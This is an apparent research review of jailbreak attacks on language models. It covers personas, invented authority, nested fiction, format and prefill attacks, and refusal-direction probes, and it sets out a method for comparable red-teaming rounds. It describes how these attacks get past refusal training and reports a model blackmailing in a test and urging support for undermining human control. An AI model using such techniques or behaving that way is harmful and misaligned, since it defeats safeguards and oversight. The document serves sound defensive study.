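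Giving the model a persona raised the share of harmful answers from 0.23% to 42.48% on GPT-4, from 1.40% to 61.03% on Claude 2, and from 0.23% to 35.92% on the open-weight model Vicuna. The judge missed about a third of the harmful answers in a hand-labelled sample, so the true rates were probably higher. However, some of the instructions were mild, such as a question about how someone might spread their perspective widely. A model can answer that harmlessly when it isn't playing a propagandist. Part of the increase may therefore come from the persona adding harm to neutral questions rather than getting past refusals.

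In *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used a program to develop persona prompts from 35 descriptions based on characters in novels and films. Over 40 generations, the program combined and reworded the descriptions and kept those that produced the fewest refusals. The best one reduced GPT-4o's refusals on the AdvBench requests from 99.2% to 0.8%, but harmful answers rose only from 3.7% to 4.4% because the model deflected requests instead of openly refusing them. A tester who counted only refusals would therefore have mistakenly reported a near-total failure of the model's safety training.

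The characters did make other attacks stronger. When Zhang and colleagues added the character to a persuasion attack, the attack's success rate on the same requests rose from 54.6% to 71.2%. A persona that seems harmless on its own can therefore still be a weakness worth recording.

### Invented authority and nested fiction

Role framing can also give the user a false identity. *Guarding the Guardrails* distinguishes claims of technical privilege, such as saying that the model is running in administrator mode, from appeals to experts and other trusted sources. The fake test mode that still worked on DeepSeek-V4-Pro is a claim of technical privilege. One of the developer-mode prompts that Wei and colleagues tested on GPT-4 succeeded 53% of the time.

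False authority works because a model usually can't check who is writing. Developers want the model to give a nurse, a security engineer or a historian more detail than it might give someone with no stated purpose, and a liar can claim to be any of them. Refusing everyone who mentions a profession would stop the attack but also fail many honest users. This is one reason to expect false authority to be harder to block than an encoding that hardly anyone uses for honest questions.

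Fiction adds distance between the user and the harmful content. DeepInception, a 2023 attack that Xu and colleagues include in their survey, prompts the model to write a scene whose characters create a further scene, and so on for several layers. A harmless version would be a story about a baker who writes a play in which a cook explains how to make pancakes, which still teaches the reader the recipe. The attack is another case of competing objectives if the model treats each layer as a matter of staying consistent with the story, or of mismatched generalisation if its refusal training contained few stories within stories. DeepInception's success rates cannot show which explanation is right.

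### Role framing on recent models

Most of the models in those studies are obsolete. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested three newer Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful requests and counted a success only if at least four of five judge models agreed.

Two of the models, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, were tested with six fixed transformations of each request, including DAN-style role play, encyclopedia articles, Base64 and ciphers. Of 46,956 attempts per model, 80 succeeded on Opus 4.8 (0.17%) and 17 on Fable 5 (0.04%). Franco gives no separate figure for role play, but even if every success had come from the 7,826 role-play attempts per model, the rate would have been about 1.0% on Opus 4.8 and 0.2% on Fable 5.

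Fresh framing worked better than the old templates. In another test, an attacker model rewrote each request once, without seeing the target's replies, using persuasion techniques such as authority, role play and hypothetical scenarios. The success rate was 3.00% on Opus 4.8, 0.42% on Fable 5 and 7.63% on Fable 5.1, the newest of the three. The exact size of the increase from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 is uncertain because Franco switched to a newer attacker model before testing Fable 5.1. Franco still considers the regression real because, on child safety, Fable 5.1 resisted a different, adaptive attack better than Fable 5 had, despite the same change of attacker.

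Fable 5 often returned an empty response, which could explain some of the difference between the models. But among the persuasion attempts that got a response, the success rates were still 0.69% for Fable 5 and 9.50% for Fable 5.1. Franco read a sample of the successes on Fable 5.1 and found that about a fifth opened by refusing or criticising the request, then supplied what it asked for. Zhang and colleagues found the reverse on GPT-4o, where refusals disappeared but harmful content hardly increased. A judge has to read the whole answer to identify either case.

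*ADVERSA* (2026) reports a smaller test of models from several developers. A request presented as graduate-level research succeeded on the first attempt against both Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Because the test included only five conversations per model, it shows that academic framing can work on these two models, but not how often.

The results only partly fit the predictions about durability. Encodings and article formats had almost stopped working, as expected if developers had added them to refusal training. New persuasive framings still worked sometimes, as the competing-objectives explanation predicts. But DAN-style role play also relies on competing objectives, and it had almost stopped working too. Perhaps developers can train against the fixed wording of a famous prompt as easily as against a cipher, while new wording can still exploit the same weakness.

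### Requests in the form of documents

Document-format attacks place the request inside a file, a form or a program. *Policy Puppetry*, which the security company HiddenLayer published in 2025, makes the user's message look like a configuration file that sets out what the model may and may not do. HiddenLayer first tried this on a healthcare chatbot whose system message prohibited medical advice, and the chatbot produced a treatment plan. The user's text overrode the developer's instruction, which is a different failure from answering a request the model was trained to refuse.

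For harmful requests, HiddenLayer combined the configuration format with role play and encoding. It lists 21 models from eight companies as vulnerable, although the attack needed adjustments for three reasoning models (o1, o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro). The list records whether the attack worked, but not the success rate or number of attempts. HiddenLayer did not report removing the role play or encoding to test whether the format worked alone. It found that the attack also worked in other layouts and did not need strict XML, a common format for structured data, so a filter that looks for one file format would probably miss variants.

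BreakFun uses a schema, a description of the fields a data record must contain, and the model has to fill in fields that call for harmful content. Other attacks ask for a program or database query that contains the answer, or for the next part of an unfinished document. Xu and colleagues list two such attacks, CodeAttacker (2024) and QueryAttack (2025), and note that neither needs feedback from the target model, which makes both static attacks.

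A change of style alone can get a harmful request past refusal training, without an encoding to hide its spelling. *Prompt Injection Through Poetry* quotes a study that rewrote harmful requests as verse and tried them on 25 models. Hand-picked poems succeeded more than 90% of the time on some developers' models. The words in a poem are still readable, so when a model refuses a request in prose but answers it in verse, its refusal training apparently did not carry over to the new style.

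### Does structure crowd out content?

The BreakFun paper suggests that a model concentrates so much on getting the syntax right that it may overlook what the content is for. *Guarding the Guardrails* also includes a family of attacks that divert a model's attention with complex or overwhelming tasks. This explanation is plausible, but a successful attack is weak evidence for it because a second explanation also predicts that success.

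A recipe card has fields for the title, the ingredients and the method. In nearly all the completed cards that a model saw in pretraining, a method follows the word "method". An apology there would be a very unlikely continuation, as it would be after a prefill that agrees to help. The model might recognise that it should not give the recipe and still fail to refuse, because a refusal is unlikely anywhere in the card. If this is why the format works, the developer has to teach the model to abandon the form. If the model instead fails to recognise harm inside structured text, the developer has to teach it to recognise that harm.

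*Involuntary Jailbreak* (2025) supports the second explanation for some models. Its attack prompts a model to write both safe and unsafe questions and respond to them. Models such as Grok 4, Qwen 3 and Gemini 2.5 appeared to distinguish between the two kinds but answered the unsafe ones anyway. Several weaker models failed to produce harmful answers because they could not follow the instructions. GPT-4.1-mini, for example, mixed up the safe and unsafe questions. A model may therefore resist a complicated format only because it cannot follow it, and its more capable successor could be more vulnerable.

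In the Base64 experiments, GPT-4 answered 11 of the 32 harmful requests when Wei and colleagues encoded both the request and the answer, three when they encoded only the request, and two when they encoded only the answer. If the encoding worked only by hiding the request, also encoding the answer should have added little. Wei and colleagues infer that the opening of the answer influences whether the model refuses here too, as with a prefill. The counts are small, but they suggest that a format can affect both how well a model recognises harm and how easily it can refuse.

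### What happens inside the model

Researchers can look for these effects in a model's internal state, which is a long list of numbers at each position in the text. Arditi and colleagues (2024) identified a direction in that space that corresponds to refusal. One standard way to find such a direction is to average the internal states for harmful requests, do the same for harmless ones, and subtract:

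r = mean(harmful states) − mean(harmless states)

If r̂ is the same direction scaled to length 1, then h · r̂ measures how far a state h points towards refusal. Replacing h with h − (h · r̂)r̂ removes that component and leaves the rest unchanged. Adding a multiple of r̂ pushes the model towards refusing.

A single refusal direction seems to suggest that all jailbreaks work in the same way, by keeping the model's state from moving along it. A developer could then hope to fix them together. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, tested that idea on five open-weight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and report 10,800 attempts in total. (The methods alone give 10,500; the 300 unmodified requests would account for the rest.)

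For each model they trained probes to predict, from the internal state at the last token of the prompt, whether the attack would succeed. The simplest kind calculates

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

where the weights w and the constant b come from training. Other probes could also detect non-linear patterns. When the test set contained the same attack methods as the training set, the best probes were more than 80% accurate on three models and at least 70% accurate on the other two. Guessing would have scored 50%.

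Kirch and colleagues then left one attack method out of the training data and tested the probes on it, repeating this for each of the ten most successful methods. Average accuracy was typically below 70%, and many probes did worse than guessing. Ministral-8B, which they describe as having no safety fine-tuning, was the exception. They conclude that different attacks exploit different features of the prompt.

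That conclusion is reasonable, but the probes may exaggerate the differences. A probe learns whatever feature best separates successes from failures in its training data, and that feature could be specific to particular attacks even if they share a cause. Successes were also scarce on some models. On Llama-3.2-3B, the median attack worked on 2% of requests and the best on 14%. The most effective method was a role-play prompt on Ministral, an encyclopedia article on Gemma, and an instruction to start with set words on Qwen, which at least confirms that an attack's effectiveness can vary greatly between models.

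Evidence about personas suggests some shared weakness. The personas that Zhang and colleagues evolved on GPT-4o-mini also reduced refusals on other models and strengthened several dissimilar attacks. On Llama-3.1-8B, a persona alone reduced refusals only from 99.6% to 87.5%, but adding it to the persuasion attack raised that attack's success rate from 49.3% to 80.5%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the personas weaken refusal in general, while the other attack obtains the content. They also cite earlier work in which training on text from different personalities changed a model's resistance to jailbreaks, and a steering vector (a direction that researchers add to the model's internal state) improved that resistance.

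These findings are compatible if the attacks suppress the same refusal mechanism in different ways. A cipher might keep the model from recognizing a harmful request, playing a character might outweigh its tendency to refuse, and a form might have no place where a refusal is likely. Training against ciphers would then do nothing to stop role-play attacks. Claude v1.3 fits this explanation, since it resisted popular role-play prompts but remained vulnerable to requests encoded in Base64.

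Intervening where those routes converge might protect against several attacks at once. Kirch and colleagues used their probes to shift the models' internal states towards refusal, which reduced harmful answers about as much as supervised safety fine-tuning did. But they tested this on 100 plain harmful requests, without applying any of the 35 attack methods, so the experiment does not show that one such shift would stop all of those attacks.

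## Why some open-weight models are more exposed

Template changes and prefills usually require more access than a chat window gives, and everyone who downloads an open-weight model has that access. This is one reason open-weight models can have higher attack success rates than hosted ones, but it doesn't explain why some open-weight models do so much worse than others.

### Four causes of exposure

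Whoever runs a model's weights controls the chat template, the opening of the answer and the reasoning stage. They can write the start of the reasoning and read all of it. A hosted service can hide the reasoning from its customers, so if the model writes something harmful there and then refuses, the customer sees only the refusal. Someone running the same model on their own machine also sees the harmful reasoning.

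They can also leave out the filters. Suppose a provider's filter blocks a share f of jailbreak attempts, and the model helps with a share m of those that get past it. The success rate on the hosted service is then

ASR = (1 − f) · m

If a filter blocks 90% of jailbreak attempts and the model complies with 30% of the rest (invented numbers), the attack works 3% of the time. Without the filter, it works about 30% of the time against the same model, assuming the filter had not been catching the attempts most likely to succeed.

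Tests of hosted models often measure f and m together. Timm and colleagues separated them by counting the requests that providers' interfaces rejected before the model wrote anything. The interfaces blocked most of the biology requests even without a jailbreak, although a blocked request sometimes got through on another try.

Providers can also cut off customers, but nobody can cut off a person who runs an open-weight model such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 at home. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) used OpenAI's models for comparison and as judges. OpenAI revoked the auditor's access key after the auditor sent its models questions about hazardous biology.

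The third cause is that a developer can't patch or recall the copies it has released. It can publish a better version, but an attacker can keep the old one. An attacker's main reason to upgrade is that newer models are more capable, so a fix in a new open-weight release protects mainly against harm that older copies can't cause. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute gives its July estimate that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at offensive cyber tasks.

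Finally, developers differ in how much refusal training they do and how well it works. The first three causes apply to every open-weight model, so they can explain why open-weight models as a group are more exposed than hosted ones. They can't explain differences among open-weight models, which must come from the models themselves.

### Prefill attacks on 50 models

Struppek and colleagues ran the largest test of how much an attacker gains by controlling the opening of a model's answer, a technique called prefilling. They compared prefill attacks on 50 open-weight models from six developers, including Meta's Llama 3 and 4, Alibaba's Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's GPT-OSS, Moonshot's Kimi-K2-Thinking and Z.ai's GLM-4.7. The main benchmark, ClearHarm, has 179 unambiguously harmful requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. For each request, the researchers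 prepared five versions of 23 kinds of prefill, or 115 attempts per request and 20,585 per model.

Two judge models received the original request and the response, but not the prefill. One scored how much the response would help someone do harm, and the researchers rescaled its scores to run from 0 to 1. The other gave 1 for a harmful response and 0 for a harmless one. An attempt counted as a success only if the first judge gave at least 0.8 and the second gave 1.

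Let S(r, a) be 1 if any of the five versions of prefill kind a succeeded on request r, and 0 otherwise. The two success rates described earlier, for the best single kind and for any kind, are then

ASR(best) = maxₐ [ (1/179) · Σᵣ S(r, a) ]

ASR(any) = (1/179) · Σᵣ maxₐ S(r, a)

ASR(any) can be very high even if no single kind works often. If each of the 23 kinds worked on 20% of requests, independently of the others, ASR(any) would be 1 − 0.8²³, or about 99%.

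The researchers therefore also sent each request 115 times with no prefill. The updated 0528 version of DeepSeek-R1 gave at least one harmful response to 83% of the requests. If every request had the same chance of success, a chance of only 1.5% per attempt would produce that figure. The original Qwen3 models, the smaller distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 and most of the Llama models also had high rates in this test. Kimi-K2-Thinking and the Qwen3-Next models refused most consistently.

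The table gives the results with prefills for the six large, recent models that the researchers compared in detail.

| Model | Best single kind | Any of the 23 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 74% | Near 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Over 90% | Near 100% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Over 90% | Near 100% |
| Qwen3-Next Instruct | Over 90% | Near 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (prefill in the final answer) | Over 90% | At least 99% |
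| Qwen3-Next Thinking | About 32% | 75% |

Kimi-K2-Thinking was among the best models at refusing direct requests but among the worst at resisting prefills. A model's success at refusing direct requests is therefore no reason to expect it to resist prefilled ones.

### Which openings worked

The simplest kind of prefill, a general agreement to help, averaged a 19.6% success rate across the six models. Naming the topic in the agreement raised this to 47.1%. More elaborate prefills did better, with invented scholarly references on the topic averaging 67.5% and text imitating an internal system message averaging 73.7%. Prefills that scrambled the text, for example by reversing it, mostly failed.

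The weak result for general agreements complicates the shallow alignment account. If refusal training affected only the first few words, any agreement placed there should have been enough. In the 2024 *ChatBug* study, a fixed agreeing prefill worked on most requests to Llama-3. The two studies used different models, requests and judges, and in most of the newer reasoning models the prefill opened the reasoning instead of the answer. Still, the size of the drop in success suggests that many recent models can recover from a plain agreement. A tester who tries only that opening would underestimate how exposed they are.

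The kinds that did best also varied by model. Switching languages, for instance, was effective mainly on GPT-OSS and Kimi-K2-Thinking.

### Where the harmful text appeared

DeepSeek-R1, the Qwen3 models, GLM-4.7 and Kimi-K2-Thinking usually wrote the harmful material in their reasoning, and often then refused in the final answer. Struppek and colleagues counted these as successes because the reasoning was well organised and often written as step-by-step instructions. Anyone running the weights can read the reasoning as easily as the answer. A judge that receives only final answers would record many of these attacks as failures.

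Prefills in GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning stage got harmful help on only 25% of requests, even when a request counted as a success if any of the 23 kinds of prefill worked. In most cases, the model briefly explained why it could not allow the request and then refused. But prefills in its final answer worked on at least 99% of requests. Anyone who reports a single prefill success rate for this model therefore has to state which part of the output the attacker controlled.

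The attacks on the final answer also made GPT-OSS-120B less capable. Its accuracy on a set of mathematics problems, normally 96.2%, fell by 10 to 54 percentage points with almost every kind of prefill. This limits what an attacker gains, although many harmful requests call for facts more than reasoning. A prefill written specifically for GPT-OSS succeeded on 92.2% of the harmful requests and reduced mathematical accuracy by only 4.8 points.

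A tailored prefill also raised the success rate on Qwen3-Next Thinking, the most resistant of the six models, from about 32% to 54.8%, and a further adjustment raised it to 83.8%. Part of that model's apparent resistance therefore came from testing it with prefills that weren't tailored to it. The same may be true of any new model in its first weeks.

### Size, and the limits of the study

Larger models in the same family were generally no harder to attack, and among the Qwen3-2507 Thinking models, the larger ones were easier. Struppek and colleagues conclude that exposure to prefills depends more on training data and alignment than on the number of parameters. But they based the comparison on ASR(any), which was close to 100% for most models and left little room for size to make a difference. The success rate for the best single kind of prefill would have been a more sensitive measure.

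The researchers acknowledge that most of their requests were general questions that needed little reasoning, so the results may differ for technically complex ones. They relied on automated judges, and when they checked a sample by hand, they found a few errors in both directions, but not enough to change the overall trends. They did not check whether the harmful answers were correct, but they expect that most were, because the same models are usually accurate on ordinary questions. This argument is weaker for specialised weapons knowledge, where models have had less text to learn from.

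DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi-K2-Thinking were also run in a compressed form, with 4 bits per parameter. Many people who run such large models themselves also compress them, but the results might not match those of the full-precision versions on a developer's own service.

Despite the high success rates, the researchers consider the built-in safeguards of GPT-OSS and Qwen3-Next Thinking stronger than those of earlier models. The 25% and 75% figures are consistent with this view.

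### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot's next models did not continue that progress, at least against prefills. The company introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and released the weights in November. On 9 November, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) reported in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* that the model complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests. When they started its answer with the same short text each time, it gave harmful help on up to 99.4%. This prefill worked in every domain they tested, including chemical, biological and cyber attacks.

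A fixed text is easier to reuse than the prefills in the 50-model study, which were mostly written for each request. But it can't mention the request's topic, and openings that did worked better in that study. Either this text was much stronger than a general statement of agreement, or K3.1 Pro is worse at recovering from fixed openings than the earlier models were. Testing the same text on Kimi-K2-Thinking would help separate these explanations. Without such a test, a rise from "over 90%" to 99.4% doesn't show that Moonshot's safeguards got worse.

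Moonshot tried to reduce the danger in another way, by removing cyber-related data from its training text and reinforcement learning environments while keeping general coding skills, according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). This makes sense for a developer that can't rely on refusals once the weights are public, because a prefill can't bring out knowledge the model never acquired.

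But K3.1 Pro still had considerable ability after Moonshot's precaution. UK AISI found that it performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on three new cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. It was the first open-weight model to reach that level, and it might have done even better without the precaution. The precaution did not cover chemistry or biology.

### How widely open-weight models differ

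Prefill attacks work on nearly every open-weight model, so they are a poor way to compare developers' refusal training. Attacks delivered through the user's message show clearer differences between the models.

*Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (Shukla, Ritik and colleagues, 2026) tested 70 known jailbreaks on 15 open-weight models with 1,239 harmful requests. The average success rate across the jailbreaks was 9% on gpt-oss-120b and 75% on the smallest distilled DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 billion parameters. DeepSeek made the distilled models by training Qwen and Llama models on the outputs of the larger R1, and this extra training may have weakened whatever refusals they had. The 50-model study also found that the distilled models often gave harmful answers without any prefill.

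On average, the 15 models answered 44% of the requests with no jailbreak, so jailbreaks account for only part of the 75%. The models answered about 39% of the simply worded requests and 50% of those that used technical jargon, in line with the earlier finding that neutral technical wording can get past refusal training.

An average over 70 jailbreaks also measures how a model does against a randomly chosen known attack, but a real attacker would not choose at random. Shukla and colleagues used bandit algorithms, which learn by trial and error which of many options works best. On gpt-oss-20b, one of the strongest jailbreaks overall succeeded only 6% of the time. A bandit algorithm found less obvious choices that raised the rate to 49%. When the attacker could try five jailbreaks per request, the average success rate across all the models was as high as 97%.

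The ranking from 9% to 75% is therefore a much better guide to typical resistance than to the worst case. One of the tested models, Gemma-3-27B, was also the judge. Shukla and colleagues argue that judging an answer is a different task from giving one, and Gemma's verdicts matched about 94% of the labels in a separate set of examples. A 6% error rate could still matter for a model with an attack success rate of only 9%.

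### Single messages and long conversations

In *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025), Chang, Conley and colleagues at Cisco, which sells security products for AI systems, compared eight open-weight models from different developers. They sent each model 1,024 separate attack prompts and also ran multi-turn attacks, in which another model steered the conversation over several messages.

| Model | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR |
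|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large-2 | 21.97% | 92.78% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 18.07% | 79.65% |
| Llama 3.3-70B-Instruct | 16.70% | 87.02% |
| Gemma-3-1B-IT | 15.33% | 25.86% |
| Qwen3-32B | 12.70% | 86.18% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 7.42% | 48.36% |
| Phi-4 | 6.35% | 54.20% |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 6.35% | 39.66% |

The single-turn figures, which average 13.1%, are closer to what a format-based jailbreak would achieve. The multi-turn figures average 64.2%, but they come from long adaptive conversations, which the definition of a format-based jailbreak excludes. Combining the columns would also hide changes in the models' ranking. Qwen3-32B did better than Gemma-3-1B-IT on single messages but far worse in conversations.

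Chang and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to developers' priorities. They note that Meta expects the people who deploy Llama to add their own safeguards, and that Mistral acknowledged its model had no moderation mechanisms. The technical reports from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral did not cover safety or security, whereas Google's described strict safety protocols. The low success rate of multi-turn attacks on Google's Gemma seems to support this explanation.

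However, Gemma's result could also be due to its size. The version Cisco tested has only one billion parameters, and a model that small may lose track of a long conversation before the attacker gets anything useful from it. Other attacks on the same model were much more successful. Shukla and colleagues used a bandit algorithm trained on Llama-3.3-70B to choose jailbreaks, which succeeded on Gemma-3-1B 83% of the time. A developer's silence about safety in a technical report is also only indirect evidence of how it trained the model.

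GPT-OSS is better evidence for the effect of training. It tied for the lowest single-turn rate in Cisco's test, had the lowest average in the bandit study, and resisted prefills in its reasoning stage. The three studies used different attacks and judges, so a quirk of one method is unlikely to explain their agreement.

### Testing whether openness is the cause

Open weights alone don't explain why some models are more exposed, since models from the same developer with equally public weights can differ widely. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) compared DeepSeek-V3.2 with DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, a variant for heavy reasoning. Jailbreaks raised the rate of harmful answers from 0.33% to 9.60% on V3.2, and from 11.67% to 45.33% on Speciale.

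Exposure can also fall from one open release to the next. *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) tried 96 jailbreak prompts on a series of DeepSeek models. The success rate was 66.7% for V3-0324, 39.6% for R1-0528, 34.4% for V3.1, and 25.0% for V3.1 with reasoning turned on. With only 96 prompts, the difference between the last two could be chance, but the overall decline is too large to be. On 120 harmful requests without a jailbreak, the rate fell only from 30.8% to 26.7%. DeepSeek's newer models apparently resist this kind of jailbreak better but are not much stricter about direct requests.

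Some open-weight models even match the best hosted ones. *aiXamine* (2026) scored models on three types of attack, all public since 2023. In PAIR, an attacker model keeps rewriting a prompt based on the target's answers. The "Jailbroken" set consists of fixed attacks, and the third type uses ciphers. Scores run to 100, and higher scores mean more resistance.

| Model | Access | PAIR | Jailbroken | Cipher | Overall |
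|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | Open-weight | 99.00 | 99.72 | 99.65 | 99.46 |
| Claude-4.5 | Hosted | 96.00 | 99.52 | 99.88 | 98.46 |
| GPT-5 | Hosted | 75.00 | 98.82 | 96.80 | 90.21 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Open-weight | 11.11 | 83.13 | 61.13 | 51.79 |
| GPT-4o | Hosted | 5.00 | 84.21 | 64.85 | 51.35 |

The other three Qwen3.5 models, the smallest of which has nine billion parameters, scored between 98.7 and 99.3. The hosted Grok and Gemini models in the same test scored well below them, mostly because of the PAIR attack. Access to the weights doesn't determine how a model responds to an attack in the user's message.

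Good scores on public attacks are also limited evidence of safety, because developers have had years to train against these three types. In Agarwal's audit of Kimi K3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the best score of four models on StrongREJECT, a fixed set of harmful prompts on which lower scores are safer. It scored 0.032, compared with 0.048 for Kimi K3, 0.053 for GPT-4o and 0.203 for the hosted Claude Sonnet 4.6. Yet Struppek and colleagues broke DeepSeek-V4-Pro with two prompt-based attacks.

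Access to the weights matters for prefills, although some providers also accept them on hosted models. Nobody appears to have published a prefill test of Qwen3.5, so its scores don't show whether it would resist prefills better than the 50 earlier models.

Open weights can also help people attack hosted models. Shukla and colleagues found that an attacker who practised on Gemma-3-12B succeeded on Gemma-3-27B 87% of the time, two percentage points less than after practising on the larger model directly. In a small trial, jailbreak choices learned on Llama-3.1-8B worked on the hosted model Grok 21% of the time. Practising on a downloaded model costs little, and no provider sees the attempts.

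Hosted models also vary widely. A speaker in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, said the latest models from some providers took around 30 minutes to break, while those from others took five hours. The speaker attributed improvements mainly to effort and investment, and had seen far less progress on models whose weights attackers could change.

### A government test before the weights were public

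Sometimes a model helps with a harmful task without any jailbreak. In July 2026, UK AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3's ability to carry out cyberattacks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits (programs that take advantage of a security flaw) or from carrying out offensive operations in the tests.

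The institutes published this on 23 July, four days before Moonshot released the weights, so public access to the weights can't explain the result. Kimi K3 seems to have had little effective refusal training for this kind of work, at least in the form the testers used.

Kimi K3 was also less capable than the leading closed models. On a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to compromise, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable US models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. On a benchmark of 41 exploit-development tasks, it scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, which had been the most cyber-capable open-weight model in June.

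These figures measure ability and don't show that the US models would have refused. The testers had switched off the outer safeguards on the closed US models to see what those models could do. A fair comparison of refusals would require testing each model with and without its provider's filters.

### The same weights with and without a filter

Agarwal came close to such a test by comparing two setups of Kimi K3. The first used Moonshot's own service, with its filter active and the model's reasoning turned on. The second used the official weights on another company's servers, with no such filter and the reasoning turned off. Agarwal sent each setup a set of unsafe prompts and a set of harmless prompts that look suspicious.

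| Setup | Unsafe prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's service, filter and reasoning on | 98% | 70% |
| Third-party host, no filter, reasoning off | 86.5% | 4% |

Without the filter, the share of unsafe prompts that got through rose from 2% to 13.5%, so most of the protection on these direct requests came from the weights. The filter seems to have added some protection but made the service much less useful to ordinary users. On Moonshot's service, most of the harmless prompts and 93.1% of the questions in a biology benchmark got empty responses, which Agarwal attributes to the filter. A tester who counted these as refusals by the model would have concluded that Kimi K3 was far more cautious than it is.

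Other behaviour changed more. Agarwal found that the model tried to persuade someone to support undermining human control in 7% of cases on Moonshot's service and 95% on the third-party host. In a scenario that gave the model an opportunity for blackmail, the blackmail rate rose from 4% to between 22% and 26%, depending on the judge.

These gaps can't be attributed to the filter alone, because the reasoning setting changed at the same time. A model that reasons before it answers may notice a problem that it would otherwise miss. Separating the two effects would require testing all four combinations of filter on or off and reasoning on or off. The third-party host also controlled the chat template, so the comparison leaves out prefills and template changes, which someone running Kimi K3 on their own machine could add. The 13.5% is therefore closer to a minimum for the exposure of the downloaded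 weights than to an estimate of it.

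## Setting up a first round that later rounds can be compared with

Agarwal's comparison of Kimi K3 with and without a filter was hard to interpret because the reasoning setting changed at the same time. Two red-teaming rounds held months apart can differ in many more ways, including the requests, the attacks, the number of attempts and the judge. Testers can attribute a change in the success rate to the model only if they keep everything else the same, which requires a full record of the first round.

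### The requests

The harmful requests should stay the same from round to round, and each should be harmful in any wording. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined 160 supposedly harmful prompts from an earlier comparison of jailbreaks. The models in that comparison had answered between 31% and 52% of them without any jailbreak. One was a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Only one of the ten prompts about political activities would clearly have broken OpenAI's policy if answered. A later model that refused such prompts would score better but would mainly be less useful.

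Timm and colleagues took more care over the 360 requests behind their leaderboard. Half are technical, and two outside experts rated each of these on whether it made scientific sense, whether it went beyond legitimate uses, and whether someone could make it sound innocent without changing its substance. If a request is harmful only because it states a bad purpose, an attacker can delete the purpose. The experts agreed less about chemistry and explosives, where harmful and legitimate knowledge overlap more. The other half of the requests are less technical and state their harmful aims openly. Having both kinds is useful because a model may refuse one and answer the other.

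A first round also needs harmless prompts on similar subjects as controls. Testers can send these on their own to check whether a new version has become safer or just refuses more, as Moonshot's service did when it refused 70% of harmless prompts. They can also place the controls inside the stored attacks to check whether the developer has taught the model to reject the attack format itself, as with GPT-3.5, which refused to add 1 and 1 inside an old jailbreak prompt.

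### The attacks

A tester should store the exact text of every attack, because a name like "role play" covers thousands of possible prompts. Timm and colleagues call a fully specified attack a variant. Two attacks that ask for the same structured document, one in JSON and one in YAML, are different variants. Recording the mechanism with the text lets a later tester write new variants of the same kind.

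A red team can also store the prompts that a search-based attack finds. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, ran three such searches, saved the resulting prompts, and sent the same prompts to each model under different conditions. Stored prompts also ensure that every model receives the same number of attacks. In *ADVERSA*, a live attacker model refused three times to write an attack, always when the target was Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini therefore received fewer attacks and may have looked more resistant than it was.

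The record should include failures. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) recommends keeping every prompt and response in order, including failed calls and retries. If a tester tries 500 attacks and saves only the ten with the highest success rates, some of those ten will have scored well partly by chance. Their average would probably fall if the tester ran them again on the same model, and in a later round that drop would look like an improvement in the model. The tester can avoid this by measuring the chosen attacks again on requests not used to choose them, and using the second result as the baseline.

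### Access and settings

For each attack, testers should record whether the attacker controlled the user's message, the system message, the start of the answer or the weights. They should also report a separate success rate for each kind of access.

The system message needs to stay fixed between rounds, even when it has nothing to do with safety. Park and colleagues gave seven open-weight models ordinary instructions to adopt one of five personality traits, such as conscientiousness, and left the attacks unchanged. One attack's success rate on Llama-2-7B rose from 2% without a personality instruction to 58% with one. Another attack's rate on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 54% to 2%. At least one personality raised the success rate in 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, but no trait was consistently safe or unsafe. Direct requests failed under every personality, so a test without jailbreaks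 would not have shown the effect.

All seven models are small and fairly old, and newer ones may vary less when the system message changes. Still, a provider that rewrites its default system message between two rounds could make a weakness appear or disappear without retraining the model. A tester who controls the system message can run the attacks without one and with several ordinary ones, then save the text of each. On a consumer chatbot, the provider controls the system message, and the best available substitute for saving its text is recording the date of the test.

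Timm and colleagues ran most models at or near their highest reasoning level, because more reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak. That is a cautious way to demonstrate a weakness, but a tester who wants to show that a weakness is gone should also test lower levels, where it is more likely to survive. Recording the number of reasoning tokens would show whether a level named "high" involves more reasoning on a new version than on the old one, as it may.

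The remaining settings are the exact model version, the chat template, the temperature (which controls how randomly the model picks each token) and the limit on answer length. Timm and colleagues capped answers at 8,192 tokens for their earlier models and at 30,000 or 128,000 for the later ones. They found that fewer than 0.1% of responses might have been cut off by the lower cap, so it probably did not affect the comparison.

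### Attempts and the four success rates

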